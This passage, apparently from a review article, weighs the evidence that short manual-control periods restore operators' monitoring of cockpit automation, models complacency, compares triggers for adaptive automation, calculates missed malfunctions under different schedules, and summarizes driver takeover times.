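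A follow-up in the same collection added a group who could refuse to take back manual control of the gauges. Hilburn and colleagues had not finished the analysis, but their early results resembled those of the first experiment, with better monitoring for several blocks after a short manual period. Every group could receive the manual period, so the follow-up had no comparison group under continuous automation.

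The last positive result comes from an hour-long simulation with 24 pilots from Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn describe in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Ten of the pilots held an instrument rating, the qualification to fly without outside visual references. The experimenters replaced the battery's plain gauges with a display like the engine displays in modern airliners, with green, yellow and red regions. Steering was difficult for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and difficult for the last 20, to imitate take-off, cruise and landing.

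Eight pilots took the engine display back from the software for ten minutes during the easy phase, from minute 25 to minute 35, and had an altitude hold, which handles the vertical half of the steering, during the two difficult phases. Eight others got the same help at the wrong times, with the engine display returned in the difficult phases and the altitude hold in the easy one. The remaining eight got neither. The well-timed group caught significantly more automation failures than the other two groups, and still did so in the final 20 minutes, when the software was again monitoring the engines. The badly timed group did no better than the pilots who got neither.

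This may be a recovery effect in pilots, as Parasuraman and his co-authors interpreted it, but the design cannot separate the lingering effect of the manual period from the immediate effect of the altitude hold. In the final phase, when the experimenters measured the benefit, the well-timed pilots were steering in one dimension while the control pilots were steering in two, so the well-timed pilots had more attention to spare for the engines.

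The badly timed group offers a rough check on this. Those pilots controlled the engines manually at some point in the first phase, then monitored the automated display in the middle phase with lighter steering. If a manual period reliably improved monitoring, they should have done better than the control group in the middle phase. Scerbo and Mouloua's contributors report no significant difference between the two groups. This is some evidence against the recovery effect, but with eight pilots in each group the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and so early in the hour the pilots may have had little lost attention to restore.

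### Two experiments without a recovery effect

Mustapha Mouloua, one of the original experimenters, later supervised a doctoral dissertation on the question at the University of Central Florida. In that dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) set out to find how short a manual period could be and still restore monitoring. A short period would demand less of the crew and be easier to fit into a flight.

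Jones tested 54 undergraduates on the task battery in four 25-minute sessions. Half of them monitored the gauges manually for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation between the manual periods, and the other half monitored the automation throughout. Each half had three groups of nine, whose software correctly handled 30%, 60% or 90% of the malfunctions. During the manual periods the students detected significantly more malfunctions and responded faster, but this advantage disappeared once the software took over again.

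Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), who included Mouloua, tested whether results from the original battery carry over to its successor, MATB-II, and whether the old cathode-ray screens had made a difference. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, they assigned 60 people to the old or the new battery, on an old screen or a flat one, and gave all four groups a manual period in the middle of the experiment. A fifth group used the old battery on the old screen and had no manual period. The manual period had no significant effect on monitoring, but the version of the battery did.

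| Experiment | Participants | Manual periods | Recovery effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison, main experiment | 18 non-pilots, three groups | One of 10 minutes, after 40 minutes | Yes, fading |
| Morrison, pilot version | Pilots, number not stated | One of 10 minutes, after 40 minutes | Yes |
| Morrison, two returns | Non-pilots, number not stated | Two of 10 minutes, 20 minutes apart | Yes, compared with earlier blocks |
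| Scerbo and Mouloua | 24 pilots, three groups of 8 | One of 10 minutes, in the easy phase | Yes, but with steering help at the same time |
| Jones | 54 students | 5 minutes, about every 20 minutes | None |
| Stader and colleagues | 60 people | One, mid-experiment | Not significant |

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between Jones's experiment and the earlier ones is the length of the manual period, which was five minutes in Jones's and ten in every experiment that found the effect. The gap between manual periods is a less likely explanation, since the Navy's version with two returns also had 20 minutes of automation between them and the benefit came back. Total manual time is also unlikely to be the reason, because Jones's students, with a manual period in each session, would have spent about twice as long on the gauges by hand as the people in the main Navy experiment.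 If length is the reason, the manual period has to be unbroken and long enough to rebuild a habit, and five minutes is too short.

That is a guess from one comparison, and the two experiments differed in other ways. The Navy participants had monitored for 40 minutes before they got the gauges back, and Jones's students for about 20. People who have lost less attention have less to regain. Nobody has compared five-minute and ten-minute manual periods with everything else held equal. A designer who wants a shorter manual period has no evidence that anything under ten minutes restores monitoring.

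Reliability could have diluted the effect of a manual period in Jones's experiment without removing it. Software that handles only 30% of malfunctions fails so often that few people would come to rely on it, so their monitoring would not decline and a manual period would have nothing to restore. At 90%, failures are rare. If malfunctions arrived at the rate the Navy used, sixteen every ten minutes, a student would have seen about one or two failures per block, too few for a reliable detection rate. Jones's 60% condition is closest to the earlier work, where the software in one condition caught nine of sixteen malfunctions, but it had only nine students in each group. With groups that small, the true difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. However, the level of reliability made no difference in the 1993 complacency experiments, so it may matter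 less than one would expect.

Having too few participants more plausibly explains why Stader and colleagues found no effect than why Jones found none. Stader and colleagues had five groups of twelve people, and only two of the groups differed in the manual period alone. Both used the old battery on the old screen, one with a manual period and one without. That comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The other three groups had no control groups of their own. The experiment therefore suggests only that the effect is not very large.

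Jones compared two groups of 27 people, a larger sample than in the main Navy experiment. To reach significance with twelve people against six, the Navy researchers must have observed a difference of at least one standard deviation, if they compared the group means in the ordinary way. If the true effect were that large, a comparison of 27 with 27 would find it about 95 times in 100. The results probably differ partly because the conditions differed in some way that matters, most likely length, and partly because the real effect is a good deal smaller than the Navy figures.

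Stader and colleagues compared the two versions of the battery and showed that the display affects how well people monitor. The display may also determine whether there is any loss to recover, since an easily seen pointer will catch the eye of someone who has stopped looking for it. It does not explain Jones's result, because Jones worked before the new battery existed. Nor does it explain the Navy result, since the Embry-Riddle pilots, who looked at coloured airliner-style gauges, also seemed to recover. Designers can infer little about the benefit of a manual period on a particular cockpit display from the size of any benefit on a laboratory screen.

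Finally, testing students instead of pilots cannot by itself explain the null results, because the people in the main Navy experiment were not pilots either and they showed the largest gain on record. Pilots may still regain the habit of scanning instruments more readily than people who learned the gauges that morning, since they have practised it for years. Both experiments with pilots gave positive results, while Jones's undergraduates did not recover. But the two pilot experiments are too small to establish that pilots recover more readily, and the second is also too confounded with the altitude hold.

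All these experiments come from one group of researchers. Mouloua was an author of the original experiment and of the 1999 and 2013 studies, and supervised Jones's. The null results are therefore hard to blame on inexperience with the test, but nobody outside the group has confirmed the positive ones. Research on supervising automation has since moved towards how people take over when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), for example, people resolved air traffic conflicts that the software had missed, and were faster when it had been doing less of the work. The experimenters also asked them at intervals about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to see whether the answers could predict a poor takeover. This is a related problem, and the study adds no evidence on the recovery effect beyond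 what Jones and Stader found.

On this evidence, a ten-minute manual period probably improves monitoring afterwards, but the benefit is likely to be smaller and shorter than the 1993 figures suggest. Justifying a scheme by this recovery effect alone would be unwise. If the crew also needs the practice, or has little else to do at the time, there is reason for a manual period even without the recovery effect, which is then a possible bonus.

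### How a person might learn not to respond

Designers would depend less on these few experiments if someone knew why a manual period works when it does. The only formal account is a connectionist model, a computer simulation in which simple units pass signals to one another through connections. It learns by strengthening or weakening those connections after each example. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, pointed out that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency appears and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory to explain these facts.

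In the model, monitoring fails because the network learns not to respond. When someone checks the gauges by hand, they repeatedly see a pointer leave its range and press a key, which strengthens the link between the sight and the action. When software takes over, the pointer still leaves its range from time to time, but the software corrects it while the operator does nothing, and the network learns from each episode not to respond. When the software misses a fault, the gauge looks much as it did in those episodes, so the operator doesn't act. A manual period provides a run of episodes in which the operator again has to press a key when the pointer leaves its range.

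The arithmetic of a single connection is enough to show how this works, though the published model is a full network. Let *s*, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the tendency to press the key on seeing a displaced pointer, and let *a* be the share of the remaining distance that each episode covers. Then:

- after each fault that the software corrects, *s* becomes (1 − *a*) × *s*, which moves it towards 0
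- after each fault that the operator corrects, *s* becomes *s* + *a* × (1 − *s*), which moves it towards 1

Suppose an operator has a tendency of 0.35 after 40 minutes of monitoring, and *a* is 0.05. Correcting sixteen faults by hand, the number in one of the Navy's ten-minute blocks, raises the tendency to 0.71. Correcting eight, or five minutes' worth, raises it to 0.57. Once the software is back and correcting fourteen faults per block, the tendency returns to 0.35 by the end of the first block after the ten-minute manual period, and in about seven minutes after the five-minute one.

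These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest how Jones could have found no effect when the Navy's researchers did. In this version, a short manual period gives a smaller gain that also disappears sooner, and a detection rate averaged over 20 minutes of automation would barely reflect it. The sketch does not explain why the Navy's participants seem to have kept some advantage for longer than one block. To explain that, a fault corrected by hand must shift the tendency further than a fault corrected by the software, which is plausible because people learn more from what they do than from what they watch.

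A single connection cannot reproduce every result. People monitored far better when the software's reliability alternated between high and low than when it stayed constant at either level, but the sum above would put their performance somewhere between the two constant conditions. According to Farrell and Lewandowsky, the full network does reproduce this result, as well as the effect of task complexity and the benefit of returning control at intervals. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they were fitting results that had already been published. Later experiments provide a better test. If the network still produces a clear recovery when given Jones's five-minute periods and three levels of reliability, something in it is wrong, because that recovery did not occur. Anyone with the model could run this test without recruiting participants.

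If learning not to respond is the right explanation, several other things should follow, and an experimenter could check each of them.

The number of faults the operator handles during a manual period should matter more than the number of minutes. Two groups could each have ten minutes of manual control, one with four faults and the other with sixteen. If the benefit comes from learning, the second group should monitor better afterwards. If it comes from a change of pace, both groups should gain equally.

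The benefit should also be limited to the task that was handed back. Ten minutes of managing fuel by hand gives no practice in responding to an engine gauge, so it should not improve engine monitoring. A rest break should not help either. An experiment could test this by comparing the returned task with a different task, a break, and a message reminding people that the software misses faults, all of the same length. This would also address a gap in the original design, where the control group received no intervention. If the break or the message worked as well as the manual period, a designer could use that instead and avoid the extra workload and chances for error that come with a handover.

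After the manual period, monitoring should decline again along much the same curve as at the start, because operators learn to rely on the software at the same rate as before. Morrison and his co-authors state that the second decline matched the first, which gives this prediction some support. Operators should learn to rely on more reliable software faster, because it corrects more of the faults, but the Catholic University laboratory's own experiments contradict this.

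The first of these predictions is a problem for manual periods in the cockpit. In the laboratory, a ten-minute manual period contains sixteen engine malfunctions, and the operator presses a key for each one. On an airliner, the engines will almost always work normally for those ten minutes, so the pilot watching them will have nothing to respond to and, according to the model, will learn little or nothing. Steering is different because an aircraft flown by hand needs a correction every few seconds, and each correction links the displayed heading to a hand movement. If the model is right, manual periods should therefore help most with tasks that demand constant action. For tasks that consist of waiting for faults, they would work only if faults were planted.

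## Choosing the task, the interval and the trigger

A designer who uses manual periods must choose which task to hand back, how long the operator keeps it, how long the automation runs in between, and what triggers each handover. Researchers have tested options for each choice, but most of their experiments measured steering accuracy or workload, and only a few counted the automation failures that people noticed.

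### Which task to hand back

Navy researchers called a task stable if a given signal always requires the same response, as with the engine gauges, and dynamic if the right response depends on circumstances, as with the fuel pumps. Steering is stable by this definition.

Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman drew thirteen guidelines from the programme's experiments, and several concern the choice of task. They advise automating the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots tend to hold on to the easier and more satisfying ones. They expect automating a dynamic task to free the most attention for other work, but also to reduce the operator's awareness the most. They also expect manual periods to help most with dynamic tasks. Their accompanying chart marks the combinations on which they had little or no data.

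If the guidelines are right, fuel management is both the best task to automate and the best one to return to manual control. Automating a demanding task frees the operator for other work but leaves them without a current picture of that task. A manual period on a dynamic task therefore restores the most understanding, but it also adds the most workload.

The evidence that performance drops more on dynamic tasks comes from two small experiments by Carmody and Gluckman in Morrison's collection, with 16 volunteers each. In one, software ran either the gauges or the fuel system for 20 minutes and then stopped without warning, and people did everything by hand for the last 10 minutes. Those who resumed the gauges showed no measurable loss, while those who resumed fuel management did worse than in sessions they had run by hand throughout. That difference was significant only in the last five minutes,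 although Carmody and Gluckman had predicted worse performance immediately after the failure. The delay may have occurred because tank levels respond slowly to pump decisions.

In the other experiment, Carmody and Gluckman stopped the simulation at an unexpected moment to test people's situation awareness. People understood the fuel display less well after the software had been managing the fuel than after it had been monitoring the gauges, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Carmody and Gluckman called their data strong support for distinguishing between stable and dynamic tasks. "Suggestive" would be fairer, since only one of the two periods had a significant result and the awareness result was borderline.

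Carmody and Gluckman also varied how often the pumps failed. People managing fuel by hand did better with twelve pump failures in ten minutes than with six. The researchers thought frequent involvement kept people's understanding of the system up to date. The result also fits the learning account of why manual periods work, in which the number of events the operator handles matters more than the minutes spent. This is a reason to hand back a task when the operator will have something to do.

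Handing back only part of a task might be gentler. In another paper in Morrison's collection, Gluckman, Carmody and colleagues tested this with ten service members and cadets who had little or no flying experience. On the gauges task, software handled pointers that rose above the normal range, and the person handled those that fell below it. On the fuel task, software ran the ordinary pumps and the person ran the emergency pumps.

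Sharing the gauges raised people's workload ratings above those under full automation. The experimenters had predicted this, because the person has to notice each fault and also work out whose job it is, which makes a stable task more like a dynamic one. Steering improved significantly only when the software ran the whole fuel system, though with ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from sharing fuel management. For simple monitoring tasks, at least, a designer should hand back the whole task.

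The best task to return to the crew is one that they supervise badly, need to understand and can actively practise during the manual period. Fuel management meets these criteria in a simulator where a pump fails nearly every minute, but in level cruise it gives the crew very little to do. Steering keeps the pilot's hands busy, but the pilot learns little from it about the rest of the aircraft.

### How long and how often

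The Navy programme used the term short-cycle automation for a task that alternated between person and machine every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this schedule on 24 non-pilots, in the same experiment that asked them to recall small deviations in the automated task. For 18 of them, each session had ten minutes by hand, ten with one task automated and ten by hand again. The other six never had automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task in the middle ten minutes. Everyone completed four sessions over two days.

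People did better on their remaining tasks while the software handled one task. Hilburn and colleagues, summarising the experiment in Morrison's collection, report gains of 0.30 standard deviations when the software steered, 0.27 when it watched the gauges and 0.49 when it managed fuel. This fits the guideline that automating a dynamic task frees the most attention. After taking the task back, people did 3.75% better on average than in the first ten minutes, probably because of practice.

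Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the benefit of automation was reliable only in the early sessions. People steadily improved at doing all three tasks by hand, while their performance with automation showed no consistent improvement, so the gap closed. A designer who measures the benefit on beginners will overestimate it for a practised crew. The study found no drop in performance when control returned to the operators, which is reassuring, but the groups were small and the handovers came at fixed times, so people could prepare for them.

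Tactical aircraft may need much shorter cycles. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, pointed out that pilots in the Gulf War often spent less than 30 seconds over a target and dropped other tasks while there. They tested six pilots, who averaged about 3,700 flying hours, in a cockpit shell with steering, fuel and monitoring tasks like those of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Control of steering switched between pilot and software every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the pilots did the other two tasks by hand throughout. Each pilot flew every cycle length at three levels of difficulty, for five minutes each.

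The pilots steered most accurately with the 15-second cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second one. Cycle length made no difference to fuel management or monitoring. The pilots rated the shortest cycle more effortful, though the difference was marginal (p = 0.06 for time pressure and 0.08 for mental effort). Of the five who completed the debriefing, three said they could not steer at their best immediately after taking over.

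The abstract concludes that excessively short cycles disrupt performance, but the steering results contradict this. In the first 15 seconds after each return of control, steering error was the same for all three cycle lengths, so the difference must have built up later in the longer manual stretches. The 15-second cycle probably did best because it ended before the error had grown. It may be a good way to share out steering, but the experiment doesn't show whether short cycles keep people alert to failures.

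Hadley and colleagues (1998) repeated the comparison with nine people, as Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) describe in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*. Steering was again best with the 15-second cycle, and this time people rated its workload significantly higher. The experimenters also recorded the brain's response to occasional high tones in the first five seconds after each switch. With the 15-second cycle, one component of this response was smaller and later, as it usually is under heavy load. People steered better by working harder, and they may not be able to keep that up for hours.

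Another experiment in Morrison's collection suggests that frequent switching hurts performance. Hilburn and colleagues let people hand the steering over to the software for two minutes at a time, whenever they liked, while they managed the fuel and the gauges by hand. People made 3 to 10 switches in each 20-minute session, and they did worse on all three tasks in sessions with more switches.

This was a preliminary analysis, and it does not show that switching caused the decline. People who are struggling have more reason to call for help, so they would switch more often and score worse even if switching did no harm. The experimenters also gave each person's schedule to someone else, who had no say in it. If those partners also did worse on schedules with more switches, switching would be the more likely cause, but the published summary does not report this result separately for the two groups.

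A system that switches according to the operator's workload can also oscillate. Heavy workload triggers the automation, the operator's workload falls, the system hands the task back, and the effort of taking over raises the workload enough to trigger the automation again. Scallen and colleagues propose a minimum time before a task can switch again. The gap between Rouse's two queue thresholds serves a similar purpose, and a designer could use both. A minimum time also lets operators learn whether they or the automation has the task.

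None of the experiments with cycles under a minute measured whether people noticed automation failures afterwards. Ten minutes is the only length of manual period with positive results for restoring monitoring, and Jones's five-minute periods produced no recovery effect. The best interval between manual periods is less certain, because the Navy participants improved after both 40 and 20 minutes of automation. Parasuraman and his co-authors, in Morrison's collection, suggest setting the detection rate the crew must maintain and returning control more often when that rate is higher. This is sensible, but the designer needs a curve of how fast that crew's detection declines, and nobody has published one for a working crew.

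### What starts a manual period

The simplest trigger is a clock, which is predictable but does not adjust to how the operator is doing. A designer can also tie manual periods to events in the flight, such as reaching cruise, or to the operator's measured performance or brain activity. Another option is to let the operator decide when to take control.

Predictability seems to help people take over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared two rules for switching off the automation in a driving simulator, one at regular intervals and the other when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers kept their eyes on the centre of the road more steadily after a regular switch-off than after one triggered by their gaze, when their eyes moved around more for some time. Drivers responded after about 10 seconds and took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their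 steering.

The gaze rule returns control when the driver is looking elsewhere, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of distraction. Drivers would face both under such a rule, however, so the comparison is still a fair warning about how it would work on the road. Merat and colleagues did not test whether regular manual driving made drivers better at monitoring the automation afterwards, and they considered regular switch-offs an impractical way to keep drivers in the loop.

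**Performance.** The Navy's criterion of 57% detection worked no better than a clock, probably because nearly everyone fell below it.

A criterion like this also needs many failures before it becomes reliable. If the software misses two faults in each ten-minute block, as it did for some people in the earlier complacency experiments, an operator meets only eight failures in 40 minutes. An operator who catches 75% of failures on average has about an 11% chance of catching four or fewer of those eight, and so getting the gauges back unnecessarily. One who catches only 35% has about the same chance of catching five or more, and so not getting them back. An airline crew may not meet eight real failures in a career, so this trigger would work for them only with seeded failures.

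Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, tested performance triggers on 17 students who controlled the water levels in two reservoirs while watching a set of gauges. In one condition, the students decided when to hand the gauges over to software and when to take them back. In others, the software took over the gauges when a student's performance fell below a criterion, and either the student or the software decided when the student took them back.

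The students sometimes tried to reset a gauge that the software was already handling, which shows that they had lost track of who had the task. They did this on 1.4% of the display updates under automation when they controlled the switching themselves. The rate was 6.1% when the software switched the automation on and the student switched it off, and 9.4% when the software did both. In a second experiment, Montgomery had the software signal the student to switch, and these errors became less common. They also became less common when the switch came after a continued decline in performance rather than as soon as performance crossed a threshold.

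Poor performance can call for opposite responses. Montgomery's software took a task away when the operator was doing badly, assuming the operator had too much to do, while the Navy's rule gave the operator a task, assuming the operator had stopped paying attention. Both rules make sense, but much of the decline in monitoring seems to come from competing work, so an operator who is missing automation failures may be overloaded. A performance trigger should therefore check how the operator is doing on other current tasks before it returns control. If steering is deteriorating too, adding a task will probably make performance worse.

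**Brain signals.** An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers funded by NASA combined the strength of three frequency bands into an index of engagement:

index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Theta covers 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. A higher index should mean the person is more alert and involved.

Prinzel and colleagues used the index to switch a steering task between manual and automatic control for 12 students, recalculating the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of recording. In one 16-minute trial, the software returned steering when the index fell below the student's resting average and took it away when the index rose above that. In another trial it did the opposite. Another 12 students, the yoked controls, each received the exact schedule produced by one student in the first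 group, so the switches did not depend on their own brain activity. A further 12 had the same number of switches at random times.

Average steering error was 8.55 for students whose own signals controlled the switching, 11.06 for the yoked students and 10.45 for those on random schedules. The first group also rated their workload much lower, at 64 against about 88 in the other two. The advantage came from the trial in which low engagement returned steering to the students. Since the yoked students had the same number of switches, the benefit must have come from the timing of the switches. But the students switched about 69 times in 16 minutes on average, or once every 14 seconds. This looks more like continuous regulation of effort than a periodic return of control, and the experiment did not test whether students would notice an automation failure.

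Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues later tested this in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Their 36 students steered, managed fuel and monitored automated gauges that sometimes failed. For half of the students, their own EEG switched the steering between manual and automatic. The other half were yoked controls, who got the same switches as a partner in the EEG group. The EEG group caught 87% of the gauge failures and the yoked group 77%, but this difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in steering, fuel management and workload. With 18 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The difference in detection was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

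There is also reason to expect little effect on gauge monitoring, because the students got only steering back and the learning account predicts a benefit only for the task the operator does by hand. However, students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire remembered more of the surrounding displays when their own EEG controlled the steering. That result comes from one of several subgroup comparisons and should be replicated before a designer relies on it.

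Letting operators decide when to use automation respects their authority and avoids surprises, but it also gives them another task. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, 18 students could press a key to automate steering for ten seconds, and 18 yoked students received the same schedule without choosing it. The students who chose had larger fuel management errors (183 compared with 128) and rated their workload higher (73 compared with 61). They caught 89% of gauge failures, compared with 82% for the yoked students, but this difference was not significant.

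Fatigue may also stop operators from turning on automation when they need it. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in Morrison's collection, gave people optional automation in two periods of a 100-minute session. In the first, those with the largest fuel errors used the automation most. In the second, when people reported more fatigue, those with large fuel errors rarely used it. Tired operators may also fail to take a task back when they should, since someone whose attention has drifted is unlikely to notice it.

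In Hilburn and colleagues' experiment on two-minute stretches of automated steering, people performed slightly worse on returning to manual control whether or not they had chosen the timing, but the decline was smaller when they had. This favours operator control, though the analysis was preliminary and the advantage may come from expecting the handover, which a warning could also allow.

| Trigger | People | Comparison | Main result |
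|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or 57% criterion (Morrison) | 18 non-pilots | No manual period | Similar gains in failure detection |
| Regular interval or driver's gaze (Merat and colleagues) | Drivers in a simulator | Each other | Steadier gaze after regular switch-offs |
| Brain signals (Prinzel and colleagues) | 36 students | Yoked and random schedules | Steering error 8.55, against 11.06 and 10.45 |
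| Brain signals (Bailey and colleagues) | 36 students | Yoked schedule | Failures caught 87% against 77%, not significant |
| Operator's key (Bailey and colleagues) | 36 students | Yoked schedule | Fuel error 183 against 128, higher workload |
| Performance or operator (Montgomery) | 17 students | Each other | Fewest mode errors when the operator switched |

For a scheme meant to restore monitoring, a time-based trigger is the best choice on present evidence. It has been shown to improve failure detection, and no other trigger has done better. A designer can schedule the manual periods for a quiet phase of flight, as in the Embry-Riddle simulation, where the same period at a busy time brought no benefit. Letting the crew postpone a period should be harmless, since early results from the Navy follow-up showed no clear difference when people could refuse one.

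### A worked schedule

The following example calculation shows how a single manual period changes the number of undetected malfunctions. It uses rounded rates close to those in the Navy experiments. It assumes a recovery after the manual period, although later experiments did not find one.

In a hypothetical session of nine ten-minute blocks, the engine gauges are automated in every block except block 5, when the operator does the task by hand. The operator catches 35% of the automation's failures in blocks 1 to 4 and 75% of malfunctions in block 5. In blocks 6 to 9, the operator catches 60%, 52%, 43% and 35% of the automation's failures.

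- **Without a manual period**, the mean detection rate is 35%.
- **With the manual period**, it is (4 × 35 + 75 + 60 + 52 + 43 + 35) ÷ 9 = 45%.
- **With the manual period but no recovery**, it is (8 × 35 + 75) ÷ 9, or about 39%.

These averages make the scheme look better than it is, because they treat miss rates under automation and manual control as comparable. An operator working by hand has to catch every malfunction, while an operator monitoring automation only has to catch the ones the software misses. Missing 25% of all malfunctions can therefore be much worse than missing 65% of the few that get past the software.

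To count every missed malfunction, let *N* be the number of malfunctions in a block and *u* the share that the software fails to catch. Under automation, a malfunction is missed if both the software and the operator fail to catch it.

1. Without a manual period, the operator misses 65% of the software's failures in all nine blocks. The total is 9 × 0.65 × *uN* = 5.85*uN*.
2. With a manual period, the four blocks before it contribute 4 × 0.65 = 2.60*uN*.
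3. The four blocks after it contribute 0.40 + 0.48 + 0.57 + 0.65 = 2.10*uN*.
4. The manual block contributes 0.25*N*, whatever the software's reliability, because the software is off.
5. The total with a manual period is therefore 4.70*uN* + 0.25*N*.

The manual period reduces total misses only if 4.70*u* + 0.25 is less than 5.85*u*. This requires *u* to be greater than 0.25 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.22, so the manual period helps only if the software catches fewer than about 78% of malfunctions. If there is no recovery effect, the eight automated blocks contribute 5.20*uN*, and the limit falls to about 62%.

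Parasuraman and colleagues' software caught either 56.25% or 87.5% of malfunctions in the complacency experiments, which puts it on either side of the 78% limit. With 16 malfunctions in each block, as in those experiments, the totals over 90 minutes are:

| Software catches | No manual period | Manual period, software off | Manual period, software as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 41.0 | 36.9 | 34.7 |
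| 87.5% | 11.7 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

At 99% reliability, which is still low for equipment that a crew depends on, switching the software off for ten minutes multiplies the missed malfunctions by about five. Nearly all the extra misses happen during the manual period. Even if the operator caught 95% of malfunctions by hand, with the other rates unchanged, the limit would rise only to about 96%.

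The last column gives the results if the software keeps running silently during the manual period and corrects a malfunction only after the operator has had time to respond. A malfunction in block 5 then goes uncaught only if both the operator and the software miss it, so the block contributes 0.25*uN* instead of 0.25*N*. The total becomes 4.95*uN*, which at every level of reliability is 15% below the total without a manual period. Without a recovery effect, the reduction is about 7%.

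This assumes that the software and the operator miss malfunctions independently, but both may miss the same subtle ones. In the worst case, for software that catches at least 75%, the operator also misses every malfunction that the software misses in block 5. The total is then 5.70*uN*, less than 3% below the total without a manual period. Without a recovery effect, the manual period does harm.

The same rates can be used to estimate the effect of shorter intervals, assuming that every manual period brings detection back up to 60% afterwards. Returning the gauges in every fourth block would give detection rates of 75%, 60%, 52% and 43% in each cycle, a mean of 57.5%. With the software as a backup, total misses would fall by 35% compared with continuous automation. Returning the gauges in every second block would halve the misses. To keep detection from ever falling below 50%, the designer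 would have to return the gauges after two automated blocks.

Without a backup, more frequent returns make the scheme harder to justify. The limit on the software's reliability stays at 78% for a return in every fourth block but drops to 72% for every second block, because the next manual period begins before the benefit of the last one has run out. More frequent returns also mean more work for the operator, and these figures leave out any harm to steering or fuel management while the operator is also monitoring the gauges.

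A backup can also undermine the practice the manual period is meant to provide. Crews will learn that it exists, even if it gives no signal at the time, and may come to rely on it. If detection in the manual period fell to 35%, the same as under automation, and no recovery followed, the total would again be 5.85*uN*, and the crew would have gained nothing from the extra work. A designer can reduce this risk by having the backup respond late and afterwards report every malfunction the operator missed, so that each miss has a visible consequence.

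## Handing control over and back

Every manual period begins and ends with a handover, and an operator can mishandle either one. A crew that took a task back once an hour on a ten-hour flight would go through about twenty handovers that continuous automation would not require. Designers therefore need to know how long people take to regain full control and what tends to go wrong as they do.

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators, where people read, play games or do puzzles until the car signals them to drive. A pilot supervising an autopilot is less detached from the task and should be quicker to look up and reach for the controls. But the pilot also has more to check before acting, so the driving figures are only a rough guide for cockpits.

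### The stages of a takeover

A person taking over has five things to do, some of which overlap:

1. **Notice the request.** People respond sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual message alone, as Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which pools 129 studies. If the automation just stops, people may do nothing. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, tested two groups of drivers in simulators. The drivers reacted quickly to a pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation failed at low speed. In one of the failures, the car slowed for a red light and the automation switched off 12 to 20 metres short of the junction.
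2. **Look.** In one simulator experiment, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had looked back at the road within 3 to 4 seconds.
3. **Rebuild the picture.** The same drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds before they had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer. In another experiment, people watched short clips of traffic, and their sense of how many cars were around them improved with the length of the clip until it levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.
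4. **Take the controls.** The 20 drivers whom Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, tested in a full-motion simulator pressed the transfer button or the brake 4.13 seconds after the request on average.
5. **Stabilise.** Schwarz's drivers then needed another 15 to 25 seconds to get back to normal driving.

People take the controls before they understand the situation. The heavily distracted drivers switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds, several seconds before they checked the mirror and their speed. A designer who measures only the time until the operator takes the controls will count the takeover as complete while the operator still knows little about the situation.

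Schwarz and colleagues arrived at 15 to 25 seconds by comparing the quick physical takeover with the slower recovery of gaze and steering. The drivers had been answering trivia questions on a tablet for a cash bonus, and many took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. Their steering also varied more in the first 30 seconds after a takeover than in the next 30.

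Both measures are coarse. The experimenters measured gaze as the share of a running 17-second window that the driver spent looking ahead, and estimated when it would reach 70%. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, even a driver who watched the road from the start would need about 12 seconds to reach 70% (0.7 × 17), because the window would still include time spent on the trivia. The steering comparison splits a minute into two halves, so it cannot show when in the first half the drivers settled.

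The estimate is still believable, because other methods give similar figures. In experiments with real cars, where a hidden human driver stands in for the automation, people took at least 15 seconds to regain their usual attention to the road ahead. The drivers in Merat's study took even longer to steady their steering.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies suggest people drive worse after a long stretch of automation than after a short one. They studied this on a test track because nobody knew how far it held in real driving. If it does hold, returning control often means more handovers but makes each one easier.

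### Four short manual periods before an emergency

Frequent returns of control might also help by letting operators practise taking over. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, tested this with 88 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the driver watched a stream of letters, one per second, and pressed a button whenever a number appeared. About half the drivers saw the stream on the windscreen, close to the centre of the road, and the rest saw it on a tablet near the gear lever, about 60 degrees away. Eye tracking confirmed that the tablet group looked at the road only 10% of the time.

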